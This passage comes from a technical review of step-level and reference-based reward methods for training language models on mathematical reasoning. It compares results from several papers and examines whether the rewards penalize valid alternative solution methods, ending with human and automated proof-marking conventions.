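Suppose, with invented numbers, that the student has written l + w = 10 and gives a probability of 0.2 to continuing with the quadratic in t and 0.5 to continuing with d². The teacher, which is given the reference solution, assigns them 0.8 and 0.1. The token t then gets an advantage of ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39, and the token d gets ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. Like SRL, self-distillation from a reference solution discourages the alternative method as soon as it diverges from the reference.

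The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, after both stages. The tests are two years of AIME, the November 2025 round of the HMMT competition, and IMO-AnswerBench.

| First stage | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training in either stage | 46.5 | 51.4 | 40.6 | 31.4 |
| Copying reference solutions | 26.6 | 30.3 | 20.1 | 21.8 |
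| GRPO with outcome reward | 56.0 | 58.8 | 42.9 | 35.3 |
| Self-distillation | 55.6 | 58.4 | 46.1 | 35.2 |
| ExpRL, whole attempts | 59.1 | 61.7 | 49.1 | 37.9 |
| ExpRL, prefixes | 58.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 35.7 |

Both ExpRL variants beat GRPO on all four tests, by 0.4 to 6.2 points. The advantage is probably real because it appears on every test, even though the table has one score per method and no error bars. Copying lowered the AIME 2026 score to 5.7% after the first stage, and 500 steps of training with outcome reward reversed only part of the drop.

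Self-distillation ended up roughly level with GRPO, but after the first stage alone it scored below the untrained model on three of the four tests. Xiang and colleagues suggest that this is because a teacher that can see the solution predicts text too unlike the student's own. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, report that performance in mathematics fell by up to 40%. Their related explanation is that a teacher that knows a lot about the solution rarely expresses doubt, so the student learns to leave out the doubts that would help it change course on unfamiliar problems.

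Xiang and colleagues don't compare the methods at equal compute, and ExpRL's judge uses extra compute. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) shows that accounting for compute can reverse a ranking. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a step reward based on sampled continuations was ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, and at an equal token budget the step reward finished 14.3 points behind. Reading an attempt once takes far less compute than completing it many times, so ExpRL should lose less ground in such a comparison, although its prefix variant needs a judgment for every segment.

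### How much the judge needs the reference

Xiang and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the reference solution by having the judge score the same set of attempts with the right reference solution, with none, and with one from another problem. They measured *misplacement*, the average of the share of wrong attempts that score above 3 and the share of correct attempts that score below 4. Random scoring gives a misplacement of about 50%.

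| Judge and subject | Right reference | No reference | Wrong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 48.6% | 48.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 17.8% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 18.8% | 36.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, mathematics | 18.2% | 38.5% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 9.7% | 8.2% | 10.0% |

In mathematics, giving the 4B judge the right reference solution cut its misplacement by more than half, but giving it a wrong one made its scores useless. Larger judges did no better than the 4B judge, and the smallest could not use the reference solution.

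However, a reference solution also contains the final answer, and Xiang and colleagues report no condition in which the judge sees only that answer. The test counts an attempt as correct if its final answer is correct, so a judge that only compared answers would make almost no errors. An error rate of 17.8% is poor by that standard. The test shows that the judge uses something in the reference solution, but that could be just the final answer.

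A training experiment in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It used 1,758 mathematics problems that the untrained model solved at most three times in eight. Step rewards from a judge without access to the answer improved the model, but less than rewards based on the answer key did, although the two had worked equally well on the full set of problems. On hard problems, then, access to the answer helps a lot even without the steps that lead to it.

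In a separate check that comes closer to what ExpRL needs, Xiang and colleagues had the model complete each prefix 32 times and compared the success rate with the judge's score for that prefix. The scores were noisy but broadly followed the success rate, which is useful evidence that the judge can recognize partial progress. They don't report separate results in either check for correct attempts that use a different method from the reference, so a judge could mark down most of these attempts and still have a low misplacement rate if they were rare.

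Programming is the only domain in the table where the reference solution made practically no difference. The judge can trace the code on sample inputs and check whether the output is right, and a correct program may look nothing like the reference. Partial credit is also harder to define, since an incomplete program may not run.

Programming is also the exception in the training results. Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 4,001 problems from mathematics, science and programming, with the 4B model as judge and without a second stage. The whole-attempt variant averaged 31.0% on the mathematics tests, against 24.9% for GRPO and 15.4% for the untrained model. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it reached 41.9%, against 55.0% for GRPO. Running a program provides an accurate outcome reward, and the untrained model already solved 36.5% of the test problems, so GRPO probably had plenty of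 correct attempts to learn from.

### Reference points on longer problems

In progressive point matching, the method of Fu and colleagues, the judge makes several yes-or-no decisions instead of giving one overall score. Before training, Gemini 3 Flash extracts a list of points from the reference solution. During training, the software splits each attempt into four chunks, and a smaller Gemini model decides which points the attempt has reached by the end of each chunk. The reward for a chunk is the number of points first reached in that chunk plus, by default, the outcome reward for the attempt.

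The method's main claimed advantage is on long problems, so Fu and colleagues tested it on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems from networks of linked quantities. A problem's length n is the number of links on the shortest path from the given facts to the answer. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with each method for 400 million tokens and measured how often it solved the problems.

| Training | n = 8 | n = 16 | n = 24 |
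|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Outcome reward | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| VeriFree, modified | 82.8% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Self-distillation | 28.3% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Judged correctness of each step | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Point matching, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, by chunk | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At length 8, where correct attempts are common, point matching by chunk was slightly behind outcome reward and far behind VeriFree. At length 24, point matching by chunk was the only method to make substantial progress. The clearer-signal theory predicts this pattern. But these problems allow few alternative solution methods, because the reference points are quantities on the path to the answer that nearly any solution has to calculate.

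The strong VeriFree result comes from a modified version. The original reward is the probability of the reference answer, which Fu and colleagues found too sensitive to the answer's format. They instead used the average per-token probability of the entire reference solution. This reward is steadier, but it is no longer fair to alternative ways of solving the problem, because the model's reasoning now has to make the reference steps likely too.

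When Fu and colleagues trained with point matching but no outcome reward at length 24, the model solved 6.3% of the problems, barely more than the untrained model. They explain that outcome reward teaches the model to format its answer and finish within the token limit. Dividing by the standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, was nearly as harmful as removing the outcome reward and left the model at 7.1%. Outcome reward alone also achieved little at this length, but more than point matching alone.

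### Competition problems

Fu and colleagues next trained Qwen3-4B on competition problems with solutions written by Gemini 3 Flash. The token limit was 8,192 in training and 16,384 in testing. The table gives the success rate of single attempts and the pass@8 on two competitions.

| Training | AIME 2025 | pass@8 | HMMT 2025 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 74.0% | 34.6% | 56.9% |
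| Copying reference solutions | 9.8% | 24.6% | 6.0% | 17.5% |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 56.0% | 72.7% | 35.4% | 55.6% |
| VeriFree, modified | 56.9% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 57.8% |
| Judged correctness of each step | 54.2% | 75.6% | 36.7% | 53.7% |
| Self-distillation | 52.9% | 72.9% | 35.8% | 59.7% |
| Progressive point matching | 53.5% | 74.8% | 37.9% | 59.8% |

With one attempt per problem, point matching scores 2.5 percentage points higher than GRPO on HMMT and 2.5 points lower on AIME, a difference of less than one problem. The results don't show a general advantage over outcome reward for problems of this difficulty, many of which the model could already solve.

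### Problems with no correct attempts

Fu and colleagues also selected 382 problems with no correct answer in 16 attempts of up to 8,192 tokens. Each was solved at least once when the prompt contained the first ten paragraphs of a reference solution.

They took the problems from *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), whose method they use as a baseline. Like the earlier method R³, POPE gives the model part of a reference solution and rewards only the final answer, so the model may finish by any correct method. Training mixes these prompts with the problems alone so that the model also learns to solve them without help. Qu and colleagues report single-attempt accuracy of up to 58% on competition tests, compared with 48% before training.

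Fu and colleagues trained on the 382 problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, at which the untrained model never succeeded. They tested with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

| Training | Single attempts | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| GRPO with outcome reward | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| VeriFree, modified | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Judged correctness of each step | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| POPE | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Point matching, reference order only | 0.04% | 3.2% |
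| Point matching, no shortcut rule | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Progressive point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

A pass@8 of 14.8% is about 57 of the 382 problems, compared with 24 for POPE and 9 for the untrained model. GRPO could learn from only about 0.2% of its attempts, while point matching could learn from about 95%. This is the clearest evidence in either paper that a model can learn from credit for reference points on problems where it learns nothing from outcome reward.

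The comparison with POPE may overstate the advantage of point matching, however. These are problems that became solvable with ten paragraphs of help, but the POPE baseline had only one. Fu and colleagues also describe no held-out problems for this experiment, so the gain may be partly specific to these 382 problems. The judge's decisions gradually reveal to the model which intermediate results are right.

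The variant that rewarded points only when the model reached them in the reference solution's order almost eliminated success in single attempts. Fu and colleagues suggest that the model can't easily reach some of the points in that order. The drop shows that flexibility about order matters. This is encouraging for alternative methods, although an attempt can reach the same points in a different order without using a different method.

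The shortcut rule, which gives an attempt credit for points that its later results make unnecessary, raised the success rate from 2.1% to 3.5%. When the training limit was 8,192 tokens, the rule made little difference. Single attempts succeeded 3.9% of the time with it and 4.1% without it, and pass@8 was 12.5% with it and 11.7% without it. The rule makes the theoretical guarantee of Proposition 4.1 possible, but its practical benefit is uncertain.

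Fu and colleagues found the early guessing at the intermediate limit of 8,192 tokens. They suspect that the model rushes to finish within that limit, but not at 4,096 tokens, where it would gain nothing because it never reaches a correct answer. They say that the model trained with the 4,096-token limit did better than the one trained with 8,192 when both were tested with 16,384 tokens. Their figures support this for pass@8 (14.8% against 12.5%) but not for single attempts (3.5% against 3.9%).

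### Checking the judge of reference points

The judge for point matching must quote the words in the attempt that satisfy each point, or state that none do. Fu and colleagues tell it to ignore whether the reasoning behind a result is sound, so a lucky guess can count as a match.

To choose the judge's instructions, Fu and colleagues put 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a reference solution into the prompt and had a model continue. With more of the solution given, more continuations should reach the right answer and the judge should find more points. They chose the instructions under which these two measures agreed best. The rank correlation was 0.856 with those instructions and 0.768 with ordinary marking instructions. If there are no ties, the two measures put about 93% of pairs in the same order with the chosen instructions and 88% with the ordinary ones. The chosen instructions probably look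 slightly better than they are, because they were selected for this score. The final check also used only eight problems.

For alternative methods, the sample's content is a bigger problem than its size. Every continuation started either from nothing or from the reference solution, so the test shows that the judge can follow progress along the reference method but doesn't deliberately include any other. The instructions for extracting points add to the concern, since each point is supposed to test whether a solution follows "the same essential reasoning path" as the reference.

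Fu and colleagues also checked the points themselves on GSM-Infinite, where the true points are known. Four models recovered between 94% and 99.7% of them. The shortcut rule depends on the links between points, but the published table for the links has exactly the same twlve numbers as the one for the points. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the accuracy of the links is unknown.

### Whether the range of solutions narrowed

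If training makes a model rely on fewer methods, problems that need other methods should become harder to solve, even with many attempts. Pass@k may then fall while the single-attempt success rate rises. Xiang and colleagues report pass@16 after the first stage, when the judge's influence is most direct.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | ExpRL, whole attempts | ExpRL, prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 72.3% | 76.4% | 77.3% | 74.3% |
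| AIME 2026 | 80.3% | 77.6% | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| HMMT | 68.4% | 67.6% | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 52.7% | 54.6% | 55.7% | 54.3% |

Both ExpRL variants scored higher than the untrained model on every test, while GRPO scored lower on two. However, GRPO had a higher pass@16 than the prefix variant on AIME 2025 and IMO-AnswerBench. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, point matching also kept pass@8 above the untrained level on AIME and HMMT, while GRPO fell slightly below it on both. There is no sign of overall narrowing in these figures.

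The larger ExpRL experiment, which used the 8B model, is less reassuring. On HMMT, ExpRL solved more problems than GRPO in single attempts (25.3% against 22.4%) but fewer when given sixteen attempts (48.0% against 49.6%). The same happened on IMO-AnswerBench, with 23.4% against 22.5% in single attempts and 44.3% against 47.4% in sixteen. This is consistent with ExpRL concentrating the model on fewer approaches than GRPO did. Both methods still exceeded the untrained model's pass@16, which was 38.6% on HMMT and 40.2% on IMO-AnswerBench, so any narrowing is relative to GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, GRPO did better both in single attempts and in pass@4, where it scored 64.1% against ExpRL's 48.8%.

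Pass@16 also fell from 88.8% to 85.3% on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. This drop means little because each question has four options, so sixteen random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. The model trained to copy solutions had the highest pass@16 on this test but the lowest accuracy in single attempts.

Pass@k can rise even when a model stops using one of its solution methods, including on problems without answer options. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often and each succeeds 20% of the time. Its pass@16 is 97.2%. If training removes every method but the reference one and raises that method's success rate to 30%, pass@16 rises to 99.7%. The loss shows in pass@k only on problems that the abandoned method could solve and the remaining one can't.

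Both papers also report entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In the ExpRL experiments, entropy dropped markedly under GRPO but stayed level or rose slightly under both ExpRL variants and self-distillation. Xiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of broader coverage. However, they also penalize the model for moving far from its starting point, and this penalty may have preserved some variety. Fu and colleagues also report steady entropy, but they had tuned a limit on the size of updates to keep it that way.

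A model can be uncertain how to phrase a step and still always take the same step, so high entropy does not necessarily mean that it uses many methods. Qu and colleagues found that rewarding entropy directly made entropy grow out of control without making more hard problems solvable.

Xiang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label attempts with nine kinds of reasoning behaviour and twelve kinds of strategy, such as using coordinates, splitting into cases or setting up a recursion. They report that ExpRL increased checking, self-correction and backtracking, but they don't discuss the strategies. Counting how many strategies the model used on each problem before and after training would show much better than pass@k or entropy whether it had given up valid methods.

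## Experiments that give credit to more than one method

A reward based on a single reference solution needs a tolerant judge or a correction such as the shortcut rule to score alternative methods fairly. Some researchers instead compare an attempt with several solution paths, with steps that recur in the model's own correct attempts, or with a marking scheme that lists more than one route. For logic puzzles, a solver can check each step without a reference solution.

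### Several candidate paths

*Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (Bhatt and Zitnik, 2026) studies medical questions, where different guidelines can lead to the same recommendation. For example, a British and a Brazilian guideline support the same answer about using a sensitive blood test for heart damage in patients with chest pain, but they reach it through different conditions. However, the training data contain only one annotated path per case.

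Their method, GUIDER, has the model supply other paths itself. The same model works in two roles with different prompts. As the *controller* it writes four candidate paths for a case, and as the *policy* it writes its own path and an answer without seeing the candidates. Each candidate m gets a coverage score,

sₘ = λ_PRM × (share of the annotated steps that candidate m contains)

where λ_PRM is a scaling factor. The scores are then turned into weights that add up to 1:

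wₘ = exp(sₘ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ), with τ = 0.2

The credit for the policy's path z is

R_proc = Σₘ wₘ × sₘ × J(z, candidate m)

where J is the word overlap between the two paths (shared words divided by all words in either), leaving out very short and very common words. The total reward is 1 + 0.2 × R_proc for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose there are two candidates, λ_PRM is 1, and the annotated path has four steps. The first candidate contains all four steps and the second, from another guideline, contains two, so their scores are 1 and 0.5 and their weights are about 0.92 and 0.08. If the word overlap between them is 0.3, a policy that writes one or the other gets the following rewards.

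| The policy's path | R_proc | Reward if the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first candidate | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| Same as the second candidate | 0.32 | 1.06 |

If the first candidate were the only one, the second path would still earn 0.30 for the words it shares with the first. Including the second candidate therefore adds less than 0.02 to the credit for following the second path. The formula uses coverage twice, once in the weight and once as a multiplier, so a candidate that differs a lot from the annotation has little effect on the credit.

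A candidate that contains none of the annotated steps adds nothing. A path far from the annotation can still earn some step credit through words it shares with better-covered candidates, and a right answer always earns at least 1. But GRPO compares attempts within a group. If all four attempts in a group are right, and two follow the annotated path while two follow a path far from it, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively, so the update discourages the path far from the annotation.

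The controller also learns by supervised fine-tuning on the annotated paths. Because it shares its weights with the policy, this training pushes the policy toward the annotated path too. It probably also makes the candidates more alike, since they all come from a model that has learned one path per case.

Bhatt and Zitnik trained Qwen3-14B on about 10,000 examples and tested it on MedGUIDE, a set of cancer-treatment questions. A judge scored how well each path followed the guideline.

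| Training | Weighted accuracy | Guideline adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Copying answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| Copying answers, then outcome reward | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Copying paths and answers | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| Copying paths and answers, then reward for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

GUIDER is 2.4 points more accurate than training on answers alone and follows the guideline much better. It is also 14 points more accurate than training with the reward for a single annotated path, but this comparison is less informative because the two runs started from different models. GUIDER started from the model trained to copy answers, while the single-path run started from the model trained to copy paths, whose accuracy had already dropped to 64.0.

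A fairer test of several paths is to vary the number of candidates. Accuracy was 77.1 with one candidate, below outcome reward, then rose to 80.3 with two and 82.5 with four before levelling off. This would be expected if alternative paths were getting credit, but extra candidates also make it more likely that at least one reproduces the annotated path. If each candidate had a 30% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of four did would be 76%, and that candidate would then get more weight.

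The adherence scores can't show which explanation is right, because the judge compares each path with the annotated one. A model that switched to an equally valid guideline would probably score lower. Bhatt and Zitnik don't report how often the trained model uses a valid path other than the annotated one. They acknowledge that word overlap can miss equivalent clinical states described in different terms.

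### Steps that correct attempts share

The reference can also come from the model's own correct attempts. *AutoRubric* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions that combine text and images. After a short warm-up, the model attempts each problem eight times. If more than three attempts are correct, a language model compares the correct ones and writes a list of checkpoints from the steps they share. It leaves out steps that appear only occasionally, on the theory that these are more likely to be mistakes or detours.

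During training, a judge decides which checkpoints an attempt satisfies, and the reward is

R = λ × right + (1 − λ) × (share of checkpoints satisfied)

where *right* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The judge goes by meaning, so notation matters little. In one published example, the checkpoints call two lengths a and b while the attempts use x, and the judge still matches them correctly.

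If the model usually solves the rectangle problem by the alternative method, the checkpoints will describe that method, because the procedure gives no priority to a textbook solution. But a correct method that the model rarely uses is at a disadvantage, because its distinctive steps look like the occasional mistakes that the procedure is meant to remove.

Suppose most of the sampled solutions to the rectangle problem use the reference method, and the checkpoints are the five reference points from the theory section. The alternative method satisfies three of them. With λ = 0.5, a correct attempt gets a reward of 1.0 if it uses the reference method and 0.8 if it uses the alternative. If a training group has seven correct attempts by the reference method and one by the alternative, their advantages are +0.38 and −2.65 respectively. Any λ below 1 gives the same advantages, since GRPO divides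 by the standard deviation. Outcome reward would give all eight attempts an advantage of zero, whereas the checkpoints penalize the alternative method, and its rarity makes the penalty large.

The result is harder to predict when two methods are about equally common. Both can earn full marks if the list contains only the steps they share, but no ordinary attempt can satisfy a list that also includes the distinctive steps of each. The language model is instructed to list steps that are necessary to reach the answer, which favors listing only the shared steps, but it decides which steps are necessary.

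Jia and colleagues obtained checkpoints for 67% of their 38,870 training problems. The rest, which include the problems the model found hardest, got only the outcome reward. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, more than three of eight attempts succeed only about 0.5% of the time. The method therefore gives no partial credit on problems the model never solves.

The trained model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives averages over five tests. The stricter measure counts a right answer only if it matches the conclusion of the model's reasoning.

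| Reward | Accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0 | 45.2 |
| Outcome reward | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| Outcome reward and a judge without checkpoints | 53.1 | 49.4 |
| Outcome reward and a judge with checkpoints | 55.3 | 53.2 |

Checkpoints raised ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points over outcome reward and strict accuracy by about 6. The gain in ordinary accuracy is small, but a lead of 1.3 points in a separate run on about 2,100 geometry problems makes it more credible. The larger gain shows that the model less often reasons its way to one answer and then reports another. Neither gain shows that the model kept its less common methods, because neither measure accounts for which method an attempt used. A model that always used the most common method could score well on both.

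### Marking schemes with more than one route

Proofs have no final answer that software can compare with a key, so training needs another standard. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal and colleagues (2025), proposed using marking schemes as rewards in subjects where answers can't be checked automatically. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) use such schemes in *QED-Nano* to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write olympiad proofs.

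Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each of about 5,000 problems. Each scheme lists results that earn points, claims that earn nothing, and faults that lose points. A scheme can include more than one route to a solution. For example, one geometry problem asks for a proof that four points lie on a circle, and its scheme has two separate chains of checkpoints, either of which can earn all 7 points. One chain uses a standard theorem about paired points in a triangle, and the other works directly with angles.

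Other schemes describe only one method. One problem asks for the number of pairs of grid paths that never meet, where one path runs from (0, 0) to (4, 4), the other from (2, 0) to (6, 4), and every move goes right or up. The scheme's method is to count all 4,900 pairs and subtract the 3,150 that meet, which leaves 1,750. A solver could also go through the grid diagonal by diagonal and keep a table of how many ways the two paths can reach each pair of different points. This takes longer but is valid. A grader who followed the scheme literally would give this solution 1 point out of 7, for the final answer. Any further points depend on whether the grader treats its steps as equivalent to the listed ones.

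A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, grades the proofs during training. GRPO then compares 16 attempts at the same problem. Suppose four attempts score 7, four score 3 and eight score 0. The mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation about 2.87, so the standard formula gives advantages of +1.57, +0.17 and −0.87. Dividing the points by 7 first would not change these values. An incomplete proof can thus get a small positive advantage, and it would get a larger one in a group without any complete proof.

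Qu and colleagues chose the grader's instructions by comparing its scores with human marks for 438 solutions to 22 problems. They first subtracted each problem's average, because shifting all the scores in a group equally has no effect in GRPO. The prompt that adhered most strictly to the marking scheme had the lowest average error, 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 for a more permissive version which, unlike the strict one, forbids automatic penalties for omitted steps. This average doesn't show which version is fairer to alternative methods, because if such methods are rare in the sample, the strict version can have a lower average error even if it marks them less fairly.

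They also tested whether the grader should see a reference solution alongside the marking scheme. On solutions to 60 training problems, adding the reference solution increased the error, measured against Gemini 3 Pro's marks, from 1.19 to 1.26. Two other versions of the grader also did slightly worse with it. The differences are small, but they give no reason to show this grader a reference solution when it already has a marking scheme.

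The model first learned to copy proofs written by DeepSeek-Math-V2, a 685-billion-parameter model, and then trained on the marks. The scores in the table are percentages.

| Training | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| Copying proofs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| Copying proofs, then reward from marking schemes | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved two of the three scores. On IMO-ProofBench it added only half a point, well within the uncertainty, and nearly all of the improvement there came from copying. The second stage also trained the model to continue from summaries of its earlier work, which a separate model wrote, so the marking schemes may not account for all the gains. There is no comparison with a reward for complete proofs only, which would show how much the partial marks contributed.

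The experiment also does not test partial credit on problems the model never solves. Qu and colleagues removed problems with no successful attempts to make training more efficient. Of the remaining problems, only 2–3% had no successful attempt in a group of 16.

An experienced evaluator who read a sample of the proofs found them clear and well structured, but noticed a strong preference for heavy computation in geometry. Qu and colleagues suggest that current reinforcement learning favours this style, and they call for methods that explore more varied strategies. They don't compare the range of strategies before and after training, so the preference may predate training. Still, a marking scheme with two routes makes both eligible for full marks but doesn't reward a model for using both.

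### Deductions that a solver can check

Ali and colleagues' reward for novel deductions needs no reference solution, because a solver checks each step. In their method, SPRING, the model translates the clues into a formal language and then alternates between a sentence of ordinary reasoning and a formal statement of what it has deduced. A deduction that already follows from the rules and the earlier steps earns no novelty reward.

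One of their examples is a puzzle about three houses. The clues imply that Bob lives in House 2 and that Alice lives immediately to the left of the cat's owner. A model can first deduce that Alice isn't in House 3, since that house has no neighbour on its right, and then place her in House 1. Both steps count as new. If it places her in House 1 straight away, "Alice isn't in House 3" doesn't count as new when stated afterwards. The model can make the deductions in any order, but the order affects how many of them earn credit.

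The basic reward and the step reward are

R_base = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy

R_step = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradiction

*Parsed* and *format* are 1 if the output can be read by the software and has the required structure, and *consistency* measures whether the steps agree with the final solution. If the translated clues can all be true together, the total is

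R = R_base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × R_step

If they contradict one another, the model gets only R_base.

A wrong attempt thus keeps half of its step reward. If every term runs from 0 to 1, a wrong attempt can earn at most 0.60, while a correct attempt in the right format earns at least 0.70. Failed attempts can earn different rewards, but none can rank above a correct one that follows the format. Unlike GUIDER and AutoRubric, this reward can give step credit on a puzzle the model has never solved.

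Ali and colleagues trained four models on 250 logic-grid puzzles and tested them on 700 others. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved completely. For outcome reward, it gives the result from the better of two prompt formats.

| Model | Outcome reward | SPRING without novelty | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6 | 19.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3 | 61.4 | 73.7 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
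| Qwen3-8B | 70.9 | 69.4 | 77.9 |

The full reward beat outcome reward for every model, and also on law-school reasoning questions and knights-and-knaves puzzles. Results varied little over three runs. Without the novelty term, three of the four models did worse than with outcome reward, so having a solver check the steps doesn't explain the benefit by itself.

The 4-billion-parameter model's successful solutions averaged 22 steps with the novelty term and 35 without it, so the reward for new deductions didn't lead this model to pad its solutions by breaking arguments into many tiny steps. The results show that the reward works, but not that it preserves variety, because Ali and colleagues don't count how many different routes the models take through a puzzle.

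The method suits subjects in which a program can check whether a conclusion follows, such as logic grids and the ordering and grouping questions in law-school tests. Ali and colleagues hope to extend it to programming, and they note that other researchers have used theorem provers to check steps during training. More open-ended subjects can't be reliably translated into formal statements. Even in puzzles, the model does the translating. If it mistranslates a clue but the resulting puzzle still has exactly one solution, the model will be rewarded for sound deductions about the wrong puzzle.

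Ordinary mathematics poses another problem, even when it is written formally. Suppose a model begins the rectangle problem by writing l + w = 10 and lw = 24. The rest of the solution follows from these two equations and the rules of algebra and geometry, so by the definition of novelty, neither the quadratic nor d² = (l + w)² − 2lw would be new. The two methods would be treated equally, but only because neither would earn credit for its main idea. A useful version for mathematics would have to measure how hard a result is to derive from the earlier steps, rather than whether it follows from them.

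### More reward for uncommon strategies

All these rewards can at best treat a rare method and a common one equally. *Uniqueness-aware* reinforcement learning, a 2026 approach, gives more credit to correct attempts that use an uncommon strategy.

A simple implementation would divide the reward for a correct attempt by the number of correct attempts that use the same strategy. Suppose all eight attempts at the rectangle problem are correct, six by the reference method and two by the alternative. The rewards are then 1/6 and 1/2, which GRPO converts to advantages of −0.58 and +1.73. Outcome reward would give no signal here, and AutoRubric's checkpoints would probably give higher rewards to the six. Dividing by frequency pushes the model toward the alternative method until both are equally common.

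This rule ignores how reliable the methods are. The rewards for a method's correct attempts add up to 1, however many there are. If five of six attempts by the reference method succeed and one of two by the alternative does, the average reward per attempt is 1/6 for the reference method and 1/2 for the alternative, although the alternative fails more often. Training could then lower the success rate of single attempts while raising pass@k on problems that only the less common method can solve. The rule also needs correct attempts to reward and a way to tell whether two of them use the same strategy. If a change of notation counts as a new strategy, the model is rewarded for superficial variety.

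## Studies of how proof graders treat methods outside the marking scheme

Markers at mathematics competitions have developed conventions for marking solutions that the organizers didn't expect, which they see regularly. Automated graders need such conventions too, and their designers write them into the prompt. The conventions matter most for unfinished proofs, where a grader has to decide how much credit to give an unfamiliar idea that hasn't yet led to a solution.

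### How people mark a competition proof

Olympiad markers usually score each problem from 0 to 7. Chen (2025), in *Guidance for problem captains*, explains how to write a marking scheme for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), where one *problem captain* is responsible for each problem. Most schemes give 5 to 7 points to solutions that essentially solve the problem and 0 to 2 to those that don't, so scores of 3 and 4 are rare. A student's total is then roughly seven times the number of problems solved, and partial credit can't lift a student above someone who solved more problems.

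To keep the two groups apart, marking schemes often don't simply add up the points for each part. Each half of a two-part problem might be worth 2 points on its own, while both halves together are worth 7.

The marking scheme for the second problem of USEMO 2021 has a separate list for each of the two official solutions. The problem asks for all integers n ≥ 1 such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n positive divisors. (The answers are 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32.) One solution writes n as a power of two times an odd number m, and splits 2ⁿ − 1 into the factors 2ᵐ − 1, 2ᵐ + 1, 2²ᵐ + 1 and so on. The other uses Zsigmondy's theorem to find a lower bound on how many different primes divide 2ⁿ − 1.

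| Points | Factoring | Zsigmondy's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | writing down the factors | writing down the bound |
| 2 | proving that one factor is a perfect square | proving that an estimate based on the bound holds with equality |
| 3 | proving that m is 1 or 3 | proving that n is 6 or a prime power |
| 7 | complete solution | complete solution |

An unfinished solution gets the points for the highest item it reaches in either list, so a student who proves both 2-point results gets 2 points, not 4. A complete solution gets 7 minus the largest deduction that applies, such as 1 point for never mentioning that the listed values of n work.

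The scheme has no list for a third method. A complete and correct solution by such a method would still deserve 7, but an unfinished one would get no marks under the scheme, because the items common to both lists are worth 0. Chen leaves these cases to the problem captain because he thinks a scheme should cover normal papers and can't be an algorithm for every paper. If one person decides all the unusual cases, similar solutions should at least get similar marks. When a problem has several known approaches, he recommends writing a separate scheme for each class of approach and counting the highest score.

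Human markers don't treat all methods equally, though. In geometry, a student can often replace a classical argument with a long calculation in coordinates. At USEMO, an unfinished calculation of this kind usually earns marks only for the geometric facts it establishes, because almost anyone can start one, and starting gives little evidence that the student could finish.

Conventions also vary between competitions. Chen describes American marking as among the least generous with partial credit and the International Mathematical Olympiad as more generous. At the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, a jury approves each problem's marking scheme, and the rules require the appeal committee to follow it. The committee can change a scheme only in special situations, with the approval of two senior officials.

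### Marking against the nearest known solution

An automated grader can imitate the practice of having one scheme per approach if it has enough worked solutions. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025), in *RefGrader*, collected many reference solutions to each problem from the Art of Problem Solving forum. Their grader, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, then works in five steps:

1. It groups the reference solutions by their main steps, the two to five ideas that unlock the problem. Two solutions belong to the same group only if they have the same main steps in the same order.
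2. It extracts the main steps of the attempt and picks the group whose steps agree with them for longest from the start.
3. It breaks a representative solution from that group into main steps and smaller sub-steps.
4. It divides 7 points among the main steps. An attempt that completes only some of the sub-steps gets part of the points.
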